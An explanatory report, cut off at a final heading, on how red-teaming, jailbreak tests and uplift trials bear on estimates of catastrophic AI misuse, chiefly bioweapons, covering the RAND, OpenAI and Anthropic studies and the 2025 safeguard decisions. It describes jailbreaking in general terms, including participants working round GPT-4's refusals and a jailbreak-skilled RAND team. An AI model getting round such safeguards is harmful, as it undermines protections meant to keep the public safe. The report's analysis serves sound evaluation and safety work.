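# Whether red-teaming and jailbreak findings raise or lower concern about catastrophic AI misuse

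## What the studies measure and how a finding can change an estimate of risk

Catastrophic AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm. Most research on it concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. Laws in California and New York set numerical thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises these laws as requiring companies to mitigate risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

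Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. Estimates of the danger therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Developers, government institutes and academics question models about dangerous subjects, try to break their protections, and run experiments with volunteers. People cite the same results as reasons for both alarm and calm. Understanding why requires knowing what each kind of study measures and how far that measurement is from an actual catastrophe.

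### The terms

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as someone who wants to misuse it. In AI, the term covers both a virologist hired to spend a week asking an unreleased chatbot for help with a pathogen and a crowdworker given an hour to make the chatbot say something vile. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six exercises on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others, and found little agreement on goals, methods or reporting. The public could see specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. Testers with little time also tended to focus on areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and left the harder areas untested. Readers can therefore learn very little from the fact that a model was red-teamed unless they also know who tested it, for how long, and what they were looking for.

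Safeguards are measures developers use to stop misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones: training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. For example, a filter might block a question about growing a dangerous bacterium before the model replies.

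A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards are supposed to block. If a chatbot refuses a question about poisons but answers after the user rewrites it, the rewritten question is a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it is a method for turning any question into one that the model answers as fully as it would without restrictions.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools open to them, usually the internet. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it as performance with the model divided by performance without it. If 10 people in 100 manage a task with a search engine and 20 in 100 manage it with a search engine and a chatbot, the ratio is 2. If people can manage the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning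 that the model has made a new kind of actor possible.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A model can leave people no better off, or worse. A ratio of success rates also leaves out their absolute size. The ratio is 5 both for a rise from one success in a million to five in a million and for a rise from 10% to 50%.

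A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies to a model that gives enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI looks at what the model can do and Google DeepMind looks at the harm that would follow. Whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore depends on the company's definition as well as on the model.

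### Three questions that are easy to mix up

Some studies test whether a model can help with a dangerous task at all. Testers give the model exam questions or practical problems and compare its answers with those of experts, without involving any would-be attacker. They often use a version of the model without safeguards.

Some studies test whether a user can get harmful help despite a product's safeguards. Testers attack the product in roughly the form the public uses, and they count how many harmful requests it answers or how many hours they need to break its safeguards.

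Testing whether a model's help changes what people achieve requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people working with the model. The model-only condition shows whether the people working with the model contributed anything or merely passed on its output.

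A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A model can contain expert knowledge that beginners fail to use, and a jailbreak can extract information that was already available in a library. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming exercises usually stop as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Such exercises show whether a model will produce harmful content, but not whether that content would make someone more able to cause harm.

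### From a finding to a catastrophe

The standard way to connect such results to actual harm is to multiply several factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four: the number of hostile actors, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They object that company thresholds measure only what the models can do, which is a source of risk but very different from the risk itself.

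An attack usually takes several steps, and all of them have to work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose there are three steps, and an attacker who reaches any one of them has a 1 in 10 chance of completing it. The whole attack then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If a model raises the chance at one step to 5 in 10, the attack succeeds five times in 1,000. The risk is five times as high, although 995 attempts in 1,000 still fail. But if the chance at that step was already 8 in 10, because the information was easy to find, even perfect help would raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter. Much of the dispute over misuse is about which of these two cases applies to a given model.

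Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates every step in the chain for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic. He compares today with a future in which the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza is ten percentage points higher because of AI, which can also help plan the attack. He assumes no new safeguards. The table lists his central estimates and the kind of evidence relevant to each.

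| Link in the chain | Today | With the AI help | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus and evade the authorities | 89,000 | 981,000 | Uplift trials; tests of the model, less directly |
| Chance that an able graduate tries in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million | Records of past attacks and of misuse |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | No study of AI models |
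| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | No study of AI models |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% | |

The number of able people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold because most of the newly able belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less inclined to try than trained laboratory biologists. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

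These are judgements with very wide margins. Righetti's 90% range for today runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end is higher than his central estimate for the world with AI help. The table is useful mainly for its structure, which shows that almost everything laboratories and test-makers measure falls in the top row, while the lower rows rest on history and expert opinion.

Jailbreak results, which have no row of their own, determine how much of the difference between the two columns would remain once a developer had put safeguards around the model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red-teamers record how long they need to get harmful requests answered, and that the developer add those hours to the time an attempt would take. If breaking the safeguards takes longer than the help would save, the attacker gains nothing from the model, but if it takes only an afternoon, the safeguards hardly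 change the estimate.

The same four factors determine the risk from cyberattacks, but AI may affect more of them there. Murray and colleagues' companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), modelled nine attack scenarios and estimated a higher total risk with AI in seven. The estimated increase came from all four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Murray and colleagues also warn against basing decisions on the study's exact numbers.

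### The two readings

The argument for more concern runs roughly like this:

1. Models give some people help with dangerous tasks that they could not easily get before.
2. A great many people have access to the models, so a small gain for each can add up to a few more who are able to do serious harm.
3. Models keep improving, so a measurement made today understates the help that will exist next year.
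4. A single success could be so destructive that even a small rise in its probability matters.

In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that he fears AI will give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", that there may be many of them, and that one will eventually act. Similarly, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, names the lowering of barriers for inexperienced actors as the most immediate misuse risk.

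The argument for less concern starts from the rest of the chain:

1. Compared with what people can already do with the internet, the help that studies have measured is small.
2. An attack also takes materials, facilities, secrecy and practical skill, and a chatbot supplies few of these.
3. Hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder with a disease.

If all three hold, the product stays tiny however much the model knows, and someone who breaks a safeguard gets help of little value. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued early on for analysing the whole chain, including access to materials and laboratories, rather than judging models by their biological knowledge. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make a person want to use a bioweapon. The United States alone produces nearly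 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

That last fact is weaker support than it looks, because it shows only that people with the training very seldom want to attack. Amodei has in mind people without the training, and we don't know how many of them would attack if they could. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is its technical difficulty, which also keeps people from trying. A tool that reduces the difficulty is dangerous if difficulty is what keeps attacks rare, but it changes very little if attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out. Neither an exam for chatbots nor a trial with well-meaning volunteers can show which explanation is right, so two people can accept every published measurement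 and still disagree about the danger.

Most of the biosecurity experts Righetti interviewed took a middle position. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Removing one barrier matters less when the others are solid, but removing several at once can multiply the risk. On this view, a finding that a model gives only a little help with one step is reassuring only as long as the model gives no help with the others.

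### When a finding should change an estimate

How much a result should change an estimate of risk depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the risk is high divided by its probability if the risk is low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), multiplying the odds one held before the result by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards. A ratio above 1 raises concern, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a dramatic result is no evidence about the danger and leaves concern unchanged.

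In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are not. Uplift trials find a clear benefit for 12 of the 20 dangerous models and, through chance or a badly chosen task, for 16 of the 80 others. This finding is three times as probable for a dangerous model (60% against 20%), so the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who knows only that a model's trial found a clear benefit should raise their estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 43%, since 12 of the 28 models with this result are dangerous. A trial that finds no clear benefit should lower the estimate from 20% to 11%, since 8 of the remaining 72 models are dangerous.

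A jailbreak test that breaks nine in ten models, dangerous or not, would succeed against 18 of the 20 dangerous models in the same group of 100 and 72 of the 80 others. Of the 90 models it breaks, 18 are dangerous, or 20%, which is the same as the estimate before the test. A successful jailbreak is therefore evidence that a model's safeguards are poor, but it doesn't change the estimate of whether the model is dangerous. Poor safeguards matter a great deal if there is other evidence that the model is dangerous.

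In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out the general case and concludes that the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer, is the wrong measure of a test's worth. The same analysis applies to clean results, such as a test of 520 harmful prompts that draws no harmful answers. If the question is whether the model fails once in 100 prompts or once in 200, this result cuts the odds of the worse rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the question is whether it fails once in 1,000 or once in 2,000, the result cuts them by less than a quarter. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, which prompts in a real test may not be. Even so, it shows why a clean result can be good evidence about common harms but almost none about the rarest and worst ones. Small trials can similarly miss an effect that exists.

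Nobody can count how many real models are dangerous, so people have to estimate the probabilities by judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts for the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They asked again after a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit from AI models. Among the 65 people who answered both times, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the shift cannot be attributed to the trial alone. When asked to imagine a later trial in which the models made success five times as common, the group gave a median of 0.7%.

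Those changes are small compared with how much respondents disagreed before the trial's results came out. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

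## The attack-planning studies of 2024 and the dispute over their null results

In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published an uplift trial on planning biological attacks. In both, the comparison group had only the internet, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups (a null result). The trials tested 2023 models that their makers have long since replaced, so the results do not show what current systems can do. But for a time the trials were the main public evidence on the question, and the dispute over how to interpret them applies to any small trial with a null result.

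### RAND's planning teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had researchers play the attackers. Each of twelve three-person teams received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, each using a different model. RAND did not name the two models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

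Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the operational side. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, which penalises lopsided plans. A plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The gap of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 times in 100. No plan from either group was good enough to carry out.

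The trial had little statistical power, so it was likely to miss a small effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect a change of 0.22 points. Their published scores imply a 95% range from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so the chatbots may have made the plans somewhat worse or somewhat better. Even at the top of that range, the average plan would have scored about 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means multiple flaws. The trial is therefore better evidence that the chatbots of 2023 could not produce a workable plan than that they gave no help.

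Refusals also make the null result harder to interpret. The first chatbot refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to search engines. One team said it was "really hard to jailbreak". The second discussed attacks more readily, but its users lost time on repeated attempts and on checking its answers. RAND was therefore testing the models' knowledge and safeguards together, and either could have produced a null result. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards. Early studies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly filled this gap.

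When RAND saw the teams struggling, it added one made up of people skilled at jailbreaks. That team's plan scored highest, at 5.24, compared with 3.24 for the ordinary team with the same chatbot and scenario. According to the chat logs, the team got its biology mostly from careful reading of academic papers and did not rely on the chatbot for its main tactics, which suggests that refusals were not what had held the other teams back. Only four experts marked the plan, and its score is somewhat inflated because it skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

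RAND also ran two teams with operational experience but hardly any knowledge of biology or chatbots. Their plans ranked last and third from last of the fifteen. The argument for concern centres on attackers who lack technical knowledge, as these teams did, and the chatbot did not make them competent planners. But RAND had no similar team with only the internet, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot helped them a little.

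Mouton and colleagues suggested that they may have found a null result because the volunteers knew too little to imitate real attackers, or because the study's design kept them from producing a realistic plan. Either problem could hide a real danger. They also suggested that a biological attack may be very hard to plan, which would fit the historical record. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, 36 used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. They acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

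### OpenAI's experts and students

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was larger, and its 100 participants worked alone. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Fifty had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone.

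The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the ordinary version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant could assemble the answers into a single weapon. Most participants finished within about three hours. Graders who did not know which answers came from the GPT-4 group scored them from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether an answer included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out).

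| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the originality of the answers, the time people took or how hard they found the tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant under the correction OpenAI used.

The experts' larger gain does not show that chatbots help experts more than students, because the experts used the research version of the model, which was more forthcoming than the students' public version. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. The difference in models may partly explain why the experts gained more. The completeness scores are doubtful because, as OpenAI itself noted, chatbots write at length, while people who search the web don't always write down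 everything they find.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and called the finding inconclusive. The education company DeepLearning.AI called the additional risk negligible in its summary, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*. Semafor, by contrast, raised the possibility in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* that OpenAI was playing down the danger because of pressure from American lawmakers.

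### How a correction for multiple comparisons works

Much of the argument was about how running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a chatbot is useless, one test still has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). With ten, it is 40%, according to a table in *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*.

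The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. As *Etymologia* (2015) explains, a study with five tests would need a p-value below 0.01 on each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to find. The last column of this table gives the chance that a single test detects a real but moderate benefit in a trial the size of OpenAI's, with 25 people in each group. "Moderate" means half a standard deviation, or roughly half the typical spread in people's scores.

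| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm, uncorrected | Threshold after correction | Chance of detecting a moderate benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 54% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 8% |

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. It did not publish the number by which it divided its significance threshold to correct for multiple comparisons. If that number was 50, each test had a 92% chance of a null result if the model gave a moderate benefit and a 99.9% chance if it gave none. A null result should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of whether the model helps.

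OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called that footnote "extremely dubious" in a February 2024 essay. He argued that the Bonferroni correction guards against fishing expeditions, in which a scientist tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports the one that worked. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a chatbot makes people more accurate. That calls for a single test, and by OpenAI's own account that test was significant. He thought the mistake was probably innocent, but that it led OpenAI to underreport the risk.

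The general case for correcting for multiple comparisons is strong. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* describes cancer studies that test thousands of genes one by one without adjustment, and gives this as one reason biomedical findings fail to replicate. OpenAI's trial had far fewer tests, but it had five measures and did not designate a main one. A researcher who can choose the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that looks significant. A later study by Amazon applied the same kind of correction.

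Marcus has the stronger argument on the central point. The correction is suited to deciding which of 50 comparisons to believe. Total accuracy is the natural measure of whether GPT-4 made people more accurate overall, and hardly anyone would suspect OpenAI of choosing it to make its own product look dangerous. Naming the main test before collecting data would avoid the dispute, and Marcus asked for a larger trial of experts with one preregistered test and no correction.

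Some of his other numbers are weaker. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. That figure is valid only if the five results are independent, but the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain the better biologists, it would tend to come out ahead every time.

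Marcus also picked out one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that mark, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and wrote that experts could be seen as four times more likely to succeed with GPT-4. If five of the fifty experts would have reached the mark with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The correction is also meant to guard against choosing the most striking of several tasks after seeing the results.

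A statistically significant result would not have settled how dangerous GPT-4 was, either. OpenAI said that in principle only a score of 10 meant that a participant had completed a step successfully, and that it didn't know how large a gain in accuracy would matter in practice. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, and so could score about the same as someone who had found nothing right. He thought that RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions, since RAND had tested only the ability to write a plan and OpenAI only the ability to find information.

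Marcus also argued that later models may help more and that one success would be enough for a disaster. These are general arguments for concern and do not depend on the correction.

### The argument that the evidence was thin

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and twelve co-authors, listed only four public studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The earliest, by Soice and colleagues in 2023, gave chatbots to small groups of students without scientific training and concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. It had no internet-only group, so it could not show that chatbots helped more than a search engine would. The next two were the RAND and OpenAI trials. The fourth, from Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave no sample size. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the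 four.

The paper concluded from this that chatbots did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to plan and conduct an attack, compared with the internet. It cited the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had reached the same view in January 2024. RAND's reading of its chat logs also supports this conclusion, because the worst outputs mostly repeated what was already online. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found step-by-step methods on the web. Since bioterrorism is rare even so, OpenAI suggested that access to a laboratory and expertise in fields such as virology were more likely to be the bottlenecks.

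That fits Peppin and his co-authors' argument for analysing the whole chain. They knew of no experiment linking a chatbot's answers to the later steps of making and releasing an agent.

They were similarly doubtful about specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins. These tools need skilled users and scarce data, and their predictions still often fail outside simulations. The paper concluded that the danger from such tools came mainly from states and other sophisticated users. It called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

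A finding of no statistically significant uplift does not establish that there was no meaningful uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* stated that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND measured a slight decrease, OpenAI found an increase whose significance depended on the analysis, and Anthropic's report left the significance of its result unclear. Together, these results are compatible with either no effect or a modest one. They are evidence against a very large effect from the models of 2023, which is roughly the conclusion that *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew from OpenAI's trial. However, neither RAND's trial nor OpenAI's measured how much the models help people make a weapon, which is different from how much they help people find information.

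The published evidence could also be thin for reasons unrelated to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review by a panel of experts, noted that key evidence about malicious actors, their technical bottlenecks and the tests themselves stays confidential to prevent misuse, and that the law often forbids the relevant experiments. If so, the published literature would be sparse whether the risk was high or low, and its sparseness is little evidence for either. But outsiders can't check confidential evidence, so they have to take warnings based on it largely on trust.

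Righetti gave a different reason for caution in August 2024. He wrote in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but that passing doesn't show a model is dangerous. A failure is good evidence of safety only if the test gave the model a fair chance to succeed. RAND's test, with twelve teams and chatbots that kept refusing, did not, so its null result is less reassuring than Righetti's argument would suggest. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a later review of companies' tests, found no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, and attributed this largely to how little the tests can reveal.

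The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on those who say that chatbots are dangerous. OpenAI leaned the other way even while it reported a null result. It wrote that ordinary statistics aim to avoid false positives, but that in a test for catastrophic risk a false negative may be far more harmful. A false alarm leads to more testing and to safeguards that annoy legitimate users, whereas a missed danger could end in an epidemic. How much weight to give the risk of an epidemic depends on how likely one thought the danger was to begin with.

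OpenAI's expectations changed within eighteen months. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of o3, its reasoning model at the time, to reach the "high" risk level for biology. The company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

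## Expert-level test scores and the precautionary safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with weapons than any of its earlier models had. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out long tasks by itself. Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, though neither claimed to have shown that it could.

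### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions about working out what went wrong in an experiment. Many combine text with images, and SecureBio wrote the questions so that a web search would not turn up the answers. They draw on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

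About three dozen leading virologists, with internet access, took parts of the test that covered their own specialties and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%. SecureBio reported that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in their own fields.

Both figures look odd because of how the test is scored. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges single statements correctly 74% of the time will get a five-statement question entirely right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The last column of the table converts other scores in the same way, assuming that every question has five statements and that mistakes are independent. The scores for named models come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on the test, and those in the bottom row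 come from the Hindustan Times.

| Who took the test | Score | Single statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22% | 74% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 35% | 81% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 44% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% | 86% |
| Leading models in 2026 | 55–61% | 89–91% |

o3's score was double the virologists', but the gap was smaller for individual statements. On this conversion, o3 judged 85% of them correctly and the virologists 74%. The 2026 scores match those of teams of top virologists. SecureBio has since reported that a model it tested before release did better than every other model it had tested.

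### Anthropic's planning trial and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. Most are rule-out tests, on which a poor score shows that a danger is absent but a good score does not show that it is present. The others are rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold and usually require a trial with people.

The threshold at issue for Opus 4 was the one for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model meets it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

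In one of the tests, an uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
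| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so none of the plans would have worked as written. But the gain with Opus 4 is hard to attribute to chance, because the 38-point gap is about twice its standard error even if the margins in the table are standard errors, the least favourable reading. RAND had found no gain in its trial, which used 2023 chatbots that often refused.

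Anthropic had worked out two thresholds for the ratio. At 5 or more, the model would create significant additional risk, and at 2.8 or less, the risk would stay acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

That caution is reasonable, because a small change in such a low denominator changes the ratio noticeably. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9.

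The upper value may have been impossible to reach. Epoch AI pointed out that five times the internet-only score would be 125%, and that Anthropic had not explained whether scores could go above 100%. If they couldn't, even a group with perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic also listed an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. That could mean a gain of 80 points or, as Epoch AI guessed, a gain that makes up 80% of the assisted group's score. With scores capped at 100%, a group starting from 25% could reach neither. In that case, the trial could have cleared the model or failed to clear it, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

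The other results pointed in different directions:

- On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have counted towards ruling the danger out and one above 80% towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17. The threshold was 27, and the previous model had managed 18.
- Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days. They found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, along with errors serious enough to stop many attackers.

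Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections but was applying them anyway. The protections include filters that check requests and answers in real time, monitoring for jailbreaks that get through, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The filters cover only a narrow range of material. Anthropic wanted to block extended help with making a weapon, not to stop people from looking up single facts such as the formula of a nerve agent.

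Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but in practice they have become permanent for its strongest models. In July 2026 it applied them to Claude Opus 5, which it treats as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones.

Other developers had less evidence to rely on. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic but none for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

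### OpenAI's "High" designation

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution, and used nearly the same words the following month when it put its GPT-5 reasoning model in the same category.

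The test results alone would hardly have made the decision necessary. On a separate set of 350 virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, all of which already beat the human average of 40%. It did better than any earlier model at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but worse than the median of 19 PhD scientists. When SecureBio gave it 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually got wrong, it got them wrong too.

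It did improve at finding and combining obscure publications. It correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on such searches, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent beginner.

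The company mainly argued that small improvements accumulate. Its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and each improvement looked minor on its own. Five successive gains of 15% amount to a doubling, yet a developer that waits for one alarming jump would never react to them. The argument is sound, but it gives no way to tell which small step matters, so that remains a judgement.

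### What "cannot rule out" means

Righetti argued in 2024 that failing a dangerous-capability test is informative while passing it is not. That point explains most of what happened in 2025. In another hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 are dangerous. A test of expert knowledge gives a high score to 19 of those 20, since a model can hardly be dangerous without the knowledge. It also gives a high score to 48 of the 80 others, which know the answers but can't turn them into practical help.

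Of the 33 models with low scores, only one is dangerous (3%). Of the 67 with high scores, 19 are dangerous (28%). A developer whose last model scored low and whose new one scores high should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that its model is dangerous from 3% to 28%. The high score itself accounts for only eight points of that rise, because the estimate was 20% before any test. The other 17 points come from no longer having the old model's low score as evidence of safety.

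As models improve, harmless ones also score high. If 76 of the 80 harmless models do, 19 of the 95 high scorers are dangerous, or 20%, and the developer learns nothing from a high score. Anthropic had reached roughly this point with the Virology Capabilities Test, which it called saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released without ASL-3 protections, scored above the experts. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. Scores still had plenty of room to rise, so the test could be used to compare models' skill at virology, but a developer that had set the experts' average as its limit could no longer use it to clear a new model.

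Whether a company "cannot rule out" danger therefore depends on its tests as well as its model. A company with only easy tests would reach that point early, whether or not its models were dangerous, and a company that ran no tests would start there. Epoch AI found no published results of biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, four of the eight companies it looked at.

### What forecasters made of the scores

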